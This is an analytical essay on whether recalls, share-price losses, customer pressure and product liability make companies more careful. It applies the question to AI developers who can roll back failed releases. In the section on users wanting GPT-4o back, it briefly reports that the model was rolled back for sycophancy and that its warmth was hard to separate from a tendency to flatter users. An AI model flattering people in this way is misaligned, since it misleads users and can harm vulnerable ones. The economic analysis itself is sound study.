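Carmakers could plausibly learn more from voluntary recalls than from ordered ones, or the reverse. A company that chooses to recall a product may investigate the problem more seriously, while one acting under orders may become defensive and do the minimum. But an outside order may shock a complacent company into changing.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied all the recalls from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers selling passenger cars in the US. Voluntary recalls reduced later mandated recalls more than mandated recalls did. The researchers attribute this at least partly to carmakers learning less deeply after a mandated recall. The effect differed between carmakers with a wide range of products and those that specialised.

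The study measures learning by the number of later recalls that the regulator had to order. A carmaker that starts routinely recalling cars before the regulator intervenes will have fewer of these even if its cars have just as many defects. Drivers would still benefit from earlier repairs, but the drop in ordered recalls isn't evidence of better cars. The result is therefore less encouraging for AI than it seems, even though most AI rollbacks are voluntary.

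Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also have been better run to begin with. Comparing voluntary with mandated recalls partly guards against regression to the mean, which should affect both, unless mandated recalls tend to happen in different circumstances. The comparison also cannot easily rule out deterrence, since a company might volunteer because it fears what the regulator will do.

Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, found a similar pattern outside the car industry. Between 2002 and 2005, manufacturers with more experience of recalls were less likely to have another, which Thirumalai and Sinha interpret as learning. Share prices did not fall significantly overall after recalls, so fear of a fall is not an obvious explanation, although recalls can hurt companies in other ways. But four years is a short period, and an unlucky run of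 recalls followed by a return to the normal rate could produce much the same pattern. Regulators may also have changed how closely they scrutinized manufacturers during those years.

*Learning from failure* (Ni, Borisov and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure that is closer to what companies do. It compares vehicle recalls from 1980 to 2019 with patents for recall-related inventions. Patents increased with recalls up to a point and then declined. A moderate number of recalls seems to encourage companies to look for solutions, while too many may overwhelm them or use up the money they would need. Patents don't depend on how many defects the regulator finds, but they are an imperfect measure of care, because a company can test its cars more thoroughly without inventing anything. The study also can't show whether a company has learned something or is trying to avoid another penalty.

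Astvansh, Antia and Tellis consider the finding that recalls reduce later recalls common enough to list as a potential generalisation. They note that nobody had yet combined the studies in a meta-analysis, and that all the marketing research they reviewed came from the US.

There is less evidence about rivals. Li and colleagues cite research by Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), which found that firms are more likely to start a recall after a competitor announces one. The competitor's recall may prompt firms to re-examine products they have already sold, or it may make their own recalls less embarrassing. The finding doesn't show that firms design their next products more carefully.

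### When the repair is a software update

A carmaker that corrects its cars over the internet doesn't have to pay for each repair, so its costs are more like those of a software firm sending out a patch. It is unclear how much this reduces the incentive to improve. Kalaignanam and colleagues measured the size of a recall by the number of cars, and in the period they studied, larger recalls would generally also have cost more. Remote recalls should have much less effect if carmakers improved because of the cost, but remote recalls of millions of cars might work nearly as well if carmakers improved because a huge recall gets the attention of managers, journalists and regulators. The same uncertainty applies to AI, where a rollback can affect hundreds of millions of people and cost the developer very little.

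In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises, might not do enough to prevent misuse. An investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). When NHTSA closed that investigation, it said Autopilot's controls on how drivers used it were too weak for how much control it had over the car. Tesla sent out a software update but did not agree with the regulator's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

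The update had five parts. Among other things, it made some warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Less than five months later, in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, explains the regulator's concerns. Twenty cars had crashed after receiving the update. Nine hit a vehicle, object or person in front of them, six lost control on slippery roads, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began with the old and new software.

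Another part of the update was meant to show drivers more clearly when automatic steering had stopped. On cars already on the road, however, owners had to turn this feature on themselves. Unlike a brake replacement, this fix came with a setting that let owners undo it, even while driving.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even if it had greatly reduced the risk. Judging the update requires comparing crashes per mile with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to calculate these rates.

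Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address problems from the original investigation, including one to reduce crashes caused by skidding on wet roads. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. Such updates make it hard to measure safety by counting recalls, because a company that can change its product remotely can fix a defect without announcing a recall. A low count may mean only that the company fixed its defects quietly. The same applies to AI developers, who can change a chatbot at any time without telling users.

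### Waymo's repeated recalls

The robotaxi company Waymo is a closer match for a chatbot developer because it owns and operates its vehicles, so it doesn't have to persuade owners to respond to a recall. When it filed a recall in December 2025, every affected car already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

That recall concerned robotaxis that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In January 2026, after the update, Waymo cars in Texas passed a stopped school bus that had its lights on. Palyekar reported for Reuters that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, was looking into the incident. The circumstances may have differed, but the failure was at least very similar, and being able to update every car helps little if the update doesn't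 fix the problem.

The company's other recalls were for different faults. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, the Miami Herald reported. In spring 2026 it recalled 3,791 that might drive onto flooded roads at higher speeds (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). In June it recalled more than 3,800 that might enter closed freeway construction zones (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026).

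These recalls are not enough to show that Waymo had become careless. Its fleet roughly tripled between the first and last recalls, so its cars would have encountered more unusual situations even if each new software version was safer than the one before. Waymo may also have reported faults sooner because remote updates made recalls easier, which would be a benefit of such updates. To tell whether Waymo was taking more care, researchers would need the number of failures per mile for each version, starting from its release.

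Some of Waymo's recalls also cost it revenue. It had no complete fix for the flooding problem when it filed that recall. On 20 April 2026, four days before its safety board decided on a recall, it began keeping its cars out of service in more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded road (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo loses fares whenever it does this, whereas Tesla has already sold its cars. An AI developer that rolls back a chatbot is more like Tesla, because most subscribers keep paying.

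A regulator can impose much larger costs. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways days before Waymo recalled them for driving in closed freeway lanes. The state said that three of them had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record doesn't date the recall, so it may be the June one rather than a second recall for the same fault. Either way, losing access to California's freeways probably costs Waymo far more than sending its cars an update.

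## Do investors and customers punish a failed release enough to deter the next one?

A car recall can lower a company's share price and drive customers away, in addition to requiring repairs and sometimes driving bans. A chatbot developer can roll back a bad release very cheaply, so losing investors and customers could be most of its penalty. In studies of car recalls, the average fall in share price is usually small and often brief. Pressure from customers is less predictable, because some of them prefer the harmful product.

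### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much an announcement changed a company's share price. Prices also move for other reasons, so the researcher first estimates the return (the percentage change in price) that the share would have had without the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this expected return.

Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, uses a standard version of the method. It compares the share with the whole stock market over 120 trading days that end shortly before the recall, and fits the line

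expected return = α + β × market return.

α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of a recall, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.7%.

The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days (the event window), then averages the totals across many recalls so that the effects of unrelated news cancel out. A short window can miss news that leaks early or comes out late, but a long one includes more unrelated news.

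The method assumes that investors make reasonable guesses about future profits. If they do, the fall in share price reflects what they expect the recall to cost, including repairs, lost sales and lawsuits, minus any loss they had already priced in. Suppose a recall would cost shareholders $100 million and investors think it has a 30% chance of happening. The company's market value already reflects an expected loss of $30 million, so the announcement lowers it by only the other $70 million.

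If investors expect a company to have several recalls a year, its share price may always be slightly lower, and the company would escape that discount if it stopped having recalls. A small share-price reaction to one recall therefore doesn't prove that the penalty is small.

### The dispute over car recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) began the dispute by finding that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of a recall, and that rival carmakers' shares fell too. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) later described the loss as nearly seven times the direct cost, and *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) described it as twelve times. Either figure would give a carmaker a strong reason to avoid recalls.

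Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same data in a paper also called *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Carmakers often announce recalls close together, so the event window for one recall can contain another, and a study may then count the same fall twice. Hoffer and colleagues reclassified the data and kept only recalls whose windows did not overlap, which cut the sample from 63 to 29. The average loss shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect on the company's own shares, meaning an effect too large to attribute easily to chance. They found no significant effect on rivals.

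Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, focused on surprise recalls. They identified 147 major recalls by the four large American carmakers in 1967–68, 1972–73, 1977–78 and 1982–83, and dropped any that the *Wall Street Journal* had hinted at beforehand, which left 91. They used each share's average return over 229 earlier trading days as its expected return. Stephan's much larger sample contains only recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles.

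| Study | Recalls | Event window | Average abnormal return | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, from 1975 to 1981 | Five days before to five days after | −2.48% | Yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of the same recalls | Five days before to five days after | −0.31% | No |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91, from 1967 to 1983 | The day before and the day itself | −0.64% | Borderline |
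| Stephan | 201, from 1980 to 2016 | Five days before to five days after | +0.30% | No |

Bromiley and Marcus's result for the two days around a recall is close to Jarrell and Peltzman's, who found a loss of 0.81% over three days. But Bromiley and Marcus also found that shares gained 1.11% more than usual on the sixth and seventh trading days after the announcement, which made up for most of the earlier fall. None of the periods Jarrell and Peltzman measured included the sixth day.

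Investors may have overreacted at first and then corrected themselves. Something similar seems to have happened after Bridgestone recalled Firestone tyres linked to rollovers of the Ford Explorer. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) found that investors initially priced in all the potential losses, and that the shares recovered as the actual costs became known. But Bromiley and Marcus acknowledged that the rebound they found might be an anomaly, and their method doesn't adjust for market-wide movements. I would be more confident in the overreaction explanation if other large samples showed a jump on the same days, but Stephan's longest window ends on day five.

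The losses were also very uneven. Of the four periods, only 1977–78 showed a significant loss, of about 1.5% over two days. NHTSA was then enforcing the recall law vigorously under Joan Claybrook, an associate of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. In that period, Chrysler lost about 2% per recall and Ford about 1.4%. Investors feared that Chrysler would go bankrupt, and Ford was in a scandal over the Pinto's fuel tank. When Chrysler was healthier, in 1967–68, its shares rose slightly around recalls. Investors seem to have punished a recall when they expected the regulator to follow it up, or when the company could not easily absorb the cost.

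Stephan leaves out Chrysler, the carmaker that investors had punished most, because it changed owners so often. The results also can't rule out a loss that would matter to a carmaker. In the window from two days before a recall to two days after, the average effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.45% to a gain of about 0.57%. For a carmaker worth $50 billion, a 0.4% loss is $200 million. That is more than double the $75 million it would cost to repair 750,000 cars, the average size of a recall in the sample, at $100 each.

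An average near zero can also hide a few serious cases. In that window, 26 of the 201 recalls had individually significant effects, when chance alone should produce about ten. They include Toyota's recall of 4.4 million cars over accelerator pedals and GM's recall of 3.1 million over ignition switches. Some of the 26 effects may be gains, and share prices make large jumps more often than the standard test assumes, so chance could explain more than ten. It is still plausible that investors ignore routine recalls but react strongly to scandals.

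Other studies do find losses. Barber and Darrough examined recalls by three American and three Japanese carmakers between 1973 and 1992 and found notable average losses to shareholders, according to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls across several industries from 1990 to 2014, reports losses that are significant around the announcement but not afterwards. I think the typical recall causes a small loss at most, which is hard to detect after a week or two. Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate of 2.48% looks too high.

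### Can a penalty deter managers who don't notice it?

Bromiley and Marcus argue that a fall in the share price can make a manager more careful only if the manager connects it with the recall. Researchers find the connection by averaging dozens of recalls, but an engineer or factory manager is involved in only a handful, which may be too few to notice it.

Individual recalls can mislead about how investors react. In about 40% of Bromiley and Marcus's cases, the company's shares did better than usual around the recall. On 64% of the announcement days, the *Wall Street Journal* also carried other news about the company. A manager who followed only a few recalls could easily conclude that investors didn't care, or even that they approved. A financial officer at Ford noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case, and rose after it announced a quarterly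 loss and a large dividend cut.

Bromiley and Marcus then asked whether selling the Pinto without fixing its fuel tank would have paid. They wrote the expected gain from selling a defective car as

G = I − P × C,

where I is the extra income from not fixing the defect, P is the probability of a recall and C is what the recall would cost. The defect pays whenever P is below I ÷ C.

Ford's income from selling the defective Pinto included the savings from not fixing 1.5 million cars and the profit from early sales, since Ford had developed the car in 38 months instead of the usual 43. I estimate this income, minus legal costs, at between $5.3 million and $21 million in 1981 dollars. The direct cost of the recall, including lost sales, was between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. Using either the low or the high estimates, Ford could expect to profit from selling the defective car if the chance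 of a recall was below about 15%.

They repeated the calculation with shareholders' losses in place of the direct cost. A 0.64% fall in Ford's $4.2 billion market value is $27 million, less than even the low estimate of the direct cost. The break-even probability rises to 20% with the low estimate of income and 79% with the high one. Over a 21-day window that includes the rebound, shareholders lost only 0.2%, or about $8 million. With that smaller loss and the high estimate of income, the defective car would have been profitable even if a recall had been certain.

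The actual chance of a recall was probably low. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of NHTSA's 29 requests to recall American vehicles led to any recall, and NHTSA made a request only after someone had documented a defect.

P and C are both different for an AI developer. Millions of people start using a chatbot on the day of its release, and many post its worst replies online, so a conspicuous failure is much more likely to become public than a fuel tank defect was in the 1970s, which strengthens deterrence. But C is lower if the developer can roll the release back within a day, and P may be no higher than it was for Ford if users don't notice the defect or don't mind it.

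The argument about attention is also weaker for senior executives, who often own shares and immediately hear about any large fall in the price. It applies better to the teams that decide whether a model needs another week of testing, because they may never see a link between their decision and the company's value.

### Companies with a good name to lose

Jovanovic's model gives a reason why punishment might work before a failure but not after it. Customers in the model can't judge quality before they buy, so they go by how long it has been since a company's last defect. After a defect the company has to charge less, and its price recovers slowly. The company chooses a level of effort equal to what a failure would cost it:

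effort = (its value now − its value just after a recall) + the direct cost of a recall.

The part in brackets is the value of the company's reputation. It grows with every year that passes without a defect, and the company takes more care as it has more to lose. Just after a recall the value is zero, so the company takes the least care. If AI developers behaved like this, the prospect of a rollback would make them careful, but a developer that had just rolled back a release would be less careful with the next one.

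The evidence for this claim is mixed. Jovanovic fits the model to recall data, which show that a recall becomes less likely the longer a company has gone without one. The same pattern would appear if some companies were better than others, but the model assumes they are all alike. The 2013 study of carmakers is also evidence against the claim, since their later cars became slightly more reliable after large recalls.

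Jovanovic estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of companies making cars and other transport equipment between 1978 and 2007. Even so, the fear of losing it was too weak to make them as careful as would have been best for society. These estimates rely on Jarrell and Peltzman's figure for the fall in share prices. If Hoffer and colleagues were right that the figure was much too high, reputation was worth less and companies had even less reason to take care.

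### Software flaws and Alphabet's two bad days

Telang and Wattal (2007) studied announcements of security flaws in software and found that the vendor's shares fell about 0.6% on average, close to the two-day loss for the carmakers in Bromiley and Marcus's study. Losses were larger for small vendors, vendors in competitive markets, and vendors that had no patch ready when the flaw became public.

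The result about patches suggests that investors worry less about a failure when the company already has a remedy, which is reasonable if the remedy prevents harm. But it also means that the ability to roll back a release quickly lowers the penalty for releasing it, as the moral hazard hypothesis requires.

The two best-known market reactions to AI failures both involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. When the error became news on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The American market fell about 1% that day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was roughly −6.5%. The shares took about two months to recover.

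Google probably lost $100 billion in market value because investors took Bard's wrong fact about a telescope, in an advertisement, as a sign that the company was losing a race. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, the day before, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind. Bing's demonstration also contained errors, but when they came to light about a week later, Microsoft's shares didn't suffer a comparable fall. An executive could conclude that Google should have checked the advertisement, or that it should have launched a chatbot sooner.

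The second fall followed a real withdrawal. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4.5% on 26 February, two trading days later. They were back above their earlier price within about three weeks, helped by reports that Apple might use Gemini in the iPhone. The Apple news could have offset a lasting loss, so the recovery doesn't show that investors had forgiven the failure.

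Both falls were much larger than those in the recall studies, but these two cases are well known because the falls were so large. A proper event study of AI failures would include those that didn't move share prices. It would also cover companies for which AI is a big part of the business. A company like Alphabet earns so much from advertising that a chatbot failure could badly damage the chatbot's prospects and hardly affect the shares.

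Developers without publicly traded shares have no daily share price. OpenAI was privately held when it rolled back the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Investors had valued it at $300 billion about a month earlier, and its employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion that October. The rollback didn't ruin the company, but valuations that far apart can't reveal a loss of 1%, or $3 billion.

For such a company, the nearest substitutes are cancelled subscriptions, lost business contracts and the terms on which it can raise money or hire staff. Outsiders seldom see these figures, but managers do. They can see cancellations within hours, so they can notice this kind of penalty much more easily than the one Bromiley and Marcus studied.

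### When customers want the old model back

Customers can also punish a company for withdrawing a risky model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which they found warmer, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI was restoring it for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 friendlier. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

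OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to replace a confusing list of models and had not presented the removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure. So we can't infer from the protest how users would have reacted to a clear warning that GPT-4o was harming people. But OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o for sycophancy in April, and the warmth that users missed is hard to separate from a tendency to flatter them.

Pressure from customers can discourage a developer from withdrawing a harmful model. Suppose a developer has 20 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and 2% of them would leave if it withdrew a model they liked. It would lose $8 million a month. It may lose far less by keeping the model if the harm falls on a small number of vulnerable users or on people who don't use the model.

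OpenAI successfully removed GPT-4o after most people had moved to newer models and the company had promised to give notice next time. This suggests that developers can make a removal easier by giving notice and waiting for users to switch first. That may be fine for a model that is merely outdated, but six months is a long time to wait if the model is dangerous.

### When customers pay for safety

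Businesses that build on a model have different interests from people who chat with it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, these businesses pay more for a safer model. The paper gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Their reputations suffer if it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

In simplified form, each agency's cost of serving a customer with the chatbot is

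a + b ÷ n^β,

where n is the amount of data used to train the model to be safe, b is the cost of accidents when n is 1, and β is how quickly extra data reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. The provider of the model chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

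The higher fee gives the provider a reason to invest even though, in the main version of the model, it faces no legal liability or damage to its own reputation. But the provider collects only part of the gain. Suppose better training would save each of ten agencies $1 million, and bargaining gives the provider half. The provider would spend up to $5 million on training worth $10 million to the agencies. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the provider more, but each one bargains alone.

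Competition among the agencies can reduce total spending on safety, even though each agency generally spends more on its own safety training than would be best for the industry's total profit. Each spends this much because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves less to gain from any investment.

This is a plausible account of how ordinary commercial pressure could make models safer without a scandal. Little of it applies to rollbacks, though, because the agencies know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, so nobody gets a bad surprise after release. Real customers often can't tell how safe a new model is, which gives a provider less reason to pay for safety.

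Another assumption in the model is that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. That may be true for a travel agency, which gains nothing from bad legal advice, but it is false for GPT-4o if the people who protested were missing the same quality that made GPT-4o risky. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the level of safety that is best for the market in the model could still be too low for the public.

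These limits suggest that customer pressure for more care is likely to come from businesses that would lose money through a model's errors and can test for them, but not from people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery.

### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

How much a developer fears a failure also depends on whom customers blame. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart billions of dollars in American sales. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but more turned away from German cars in general.

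Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found something similar after a wave of toy recalls in 2007. The recalls also hurt manufacturers that had recalled nothing. When a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have become more wary of certain kinds of toy than of certain companies.

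Rivals can benefit from a recall. The major competitors of Ford and Bridgestone gained value during the Firestone recall, and *Product Recalls and Security Prices* finds that rivals' shares generally rise briefly when a company announces a recall. The effect on rivals probably depends on whether people think the fault is peculiar to one company. Customers could reasonably blame a single developer for a careless update, but when a chatbot invents a fact, they may lose trust in all chatbots.

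A developer has less reason to be careful if customers blame the whole industry for its failures. Suppose a failure would cost the AI industry $500 million in lost business, and a month of testing that costs $20 million would cut the chance of failure by ten percentage points. If customers blame only the developer responsible, it bears the whole loss. Testing then saves it $50 million on average, more than the testing costs, so it tests. If customers blame all developers equally and this one has a fifth of the market, it loses only $100 million. Testing then saves it only $10 million on average, so it releases the model without the extra month of testing, even though the delay would have left the industry $30 million better off on average.

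Shared blame gives developers a reason to agree on common tests, since each suffers from the others' carelessness. But a small company has little incentive to keep the agreement. With 2% of the market, it would bear only $10 million of a $500 million loss split by market share, and it could win many new customers by launching first.

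## Does legal liability make developers take more care before release?

Customers and investors often have little reason to punish a company for harming somebody else, but a court can make it pay for that harm. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take the right amount of care. In practice, developers can expect to pay for only part of it, and scholars disagree about whether lawsuits have made ordinary products much safer. Lawsuits against AI developers multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and some plaintiffs allege that a developer cut its safety tests short.

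### What a developer would do if it paid for all the harm

Economists usually judge a liability rule by adding the cost of precaution to the harm that still happens. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the total as

x + p(x) × h,

where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does. The best level of precaution is the one that makes this total as small as possible, which usually means accepting some accidents.

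Liability law has two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Suppose a failed AI release would do $100 million of harm. The chance of failure is 10% with no extra testing, 5% with one month and 4% with two, and each month of testing costs $2 million. Suppose courts consider one month enough.

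| Extra testing | Cost of testing | Average harm | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One month | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| Two months | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million |

The strict liability column also shows the total cost to society, which is lowest with one month of testing. The developer pays least with one month under either rule, but the remaining $5 million of harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

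The choice between strict liability and negligence affects how many products a company releases. In a later survey, Shavell credits his 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, with showing that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity, even when everyone takes proper care. Suppose a minor update would earn its developer $5 million and benefit no one else. Proper care would be a month of testing, which would cost $2 million, and the update would still cause $5 million in harm to others, so it isn't worth releasing. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both the testing and the harm, losing $2 million, so it wouldn't release the update. Under negligence, it would pay only for the testing and make $3 million.

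Negligence is also harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because they must determine not only how much harm the company caused but also how much care it took and how much would have been best. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no court can observe and a negligence rule therefore can't control. Much of AI testing is similar. A court can find out how many weeks a developer spent on tests, but it will struggle to tell whether the testers looked hard for bad results. A developer that fears only a negligence claim may do more of the testing that a court can observe.

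### Why developers expect to pay for less

A company can't pay out more than it owns, so if the developer in the example has only $30 million, a failure costs it at most that much. Under strict liability, releasing without extra testing then costs it $3 million on average, while testing for a month first costs it $3.5 million, including the remaining risk of liability, so it skips the testing. Negligence works better here because the month of testing costs $2 million and frees the developer from liability, which is still cheaper than risking $3 million. The largest AI companies could pay for most ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe could do more harm than any of them could pay for.

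Developers also have less reason to take care when victims can't prove what harmed them. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) cites an estimate that the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, might have caused 7.5 heart attacks per 1,000 users. But about 950,000 Americans had heart attacks each year anyway, so a patient could rarely be sure that the drug was to blame. If only 30% of victims can prove their case, a company that does $100 million of harm will pay $30 million. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by a little over three, but they would need to know how many victims had gone uncompensated.

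Chatbots keep records of conversations, so it is often easy to prove what a chatbot wrote to someone. It is much harder to prove what that person would have done without the chatbot, especially if they were already ill.

Lawsuits are also slow. Carmakers may not learn the full legal consequences of a design for decades, according to *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998). By then the law, jurors' attitudes and the methods for proving what caused an injury may all have changed. A manager choosing a launch date this month may give little weight to a payment that distant and uncertain.

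However, one verdict can cost a company far more than the damages in that case. Garber and Adams explain that a carmaker may face dozens of suits over the same alleged defect, of which only five or ten go to trial. Those few verdicts affect the settlements in all the others, and a well-publicised loss can bring in new claimants. A company cannot cap these losses once they start to mount, so a cautious one might take more care than its average legal bill would justify.

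### Would companies be careful without lawsuits?

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show that in an idealised market where customers can see how careful a company is, their willingness to pay for safety gives the company all the incentive it needs. In the example above, a month of testing costs $2 million and spares people $5 million of harm on average. If those people are all customers who can see that the developer did the testing, they will pay up to $5 million more for the model. The developer would then have enough reason to test without liability, which would only add legal fees.

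The result reverses if customers can't see how much care a company takes. A company that tests more can't charge more for it, so without liability it takes as little care as it can. Strict liability then does better unless legal costs are extremely high.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that makers of many widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful, because bad publicity drives away customers and regulators set safety standards. They estimated that for every dollar victims receive through liability claims, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs. They also cited studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines that had not found clear safety gains from liability.

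The table shows how such costs could outweigh the benefit of more care. Under strict liability, the developer tests for a month and victims receive $5 million on average. Legal costs add another $5 million, and the total cost to society is $12 million. With no liability and no extra testing, the total is $10 million. Liability would lower the total only if the month of testing cut the chance of failure below 4%.

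In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators and concluded too much from a few studies. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, since it gives injured people a way to hold a company responsible for wronging them.

The two sides also disagree about bystanders. Daughety and Reinganum note that Polinsky and Shavell would make companies pay for harm to third parties, because a bystander's losses don't lower the price that customers will pay. Goldberg and Zipursky answered that it can be hard to say who is a bystander, as with the family of someone who smokes at home. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. One lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a murder-suicide in which a customer killed a woman who wasn't a customer.

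Researchers can rarely observe how much care a company took, so Garber and Adams studied carmakers' incentive to be careful by looking at sales and share prices after verdicts in car cases. A fall in either would show that a carmaker had a reason to be careful, but not that it took more care.

Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning makes AI a better candidate for liability than cars. A car buyer can look up crash-test results and check for airbags, but someone choosing a chatbot can learn very little about how its developer tested it. Regulators also have far less experience with chatbots than with cars. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* is sceptical of liability in general but accepts that it can help when customers don't know enough about the risks.

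Competition may also strengthen the case for liability. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that making companies pay for part of the harm their products cause can work well alongside their concern for their reputations. But a company gains less from a good reputation when its rivals' products become more like its own. If customers come to see the leading chatbots as interchangeable, developers may need stronger legal incentives to take care.

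### Does the chance to recall a product make companies less careful?

Recalls and warnings can create the same moral hazard as rollbacks, because some work extremely well. In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that gas grills it had sold to nearly 1,000 people might not turn off. It offered the buyers a refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills.

Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, tells this story to introduce a model of a manufacturer that discovers how dangerous its product is only after selling it. The model compares three rules:

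- With no liability, the manufacturer never pays for injuries, so it has no reason to warn anyone.
- With strict liability, it pays for all injuries, so it offers to buy back a product that turns out to be very dangerous.
- With a duty to warn, it pays only if it fails to give a warning that would have been worth its cost.

Before the sale, the manufacturer can spend an amount e to reduce the chance, π(e), that the product is dangerous. Let h be the average harm a dangerous product would do if nobody acted, and let B be the average saving from a warning or buyback, after its costs. The manufacturer spends more on safety until

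−π′(e) × (h − B) = 1.

At that point, another dollar of precaution reduces the average remaining loss by one dollar. If a warning or buyback can avoid more of the loss, B is larger and the manufacturer spends less on precaution before sale. B is zero with no liability, larger with strict liability, and largest with a duty to warn. The manufacturer therefore takes the most care before sale when it faces no liability and the least when it has a duty to warn.

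The lower care in Spier's model is good for society, which weakens the model's apparent support for the moral hazard hypothesis. The duty to warn produces the best overall outcome and no liability the worst, because warnings prevent harm more cheaply than extra precaution would. The lower care depends on customers being able to see how safe the product is when they buy it. With no liability, they know nobody will warn them later, so they pay a large premium for a safe product.

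Spier expects the result to change if customers can't see this, as is usual with chatbots. Suppose a dangerous release would do $100 million of harm, and a warning that costs the developer $1 million would prevent $60 million of it. The remaining loss, including the warning, is $41 million, so a precaution that makes a dangerous release five percentage points less likely is worth about $2 million to society. But if the warning frees the developer from liability, the precaution saves the developer only 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, so it wouldn't spend $1 million on it. If the developer were strictly liable for the $40 million of harm that the warning didn't prevent, the precaution would save it about $2 million, and it would spend the $1 million.

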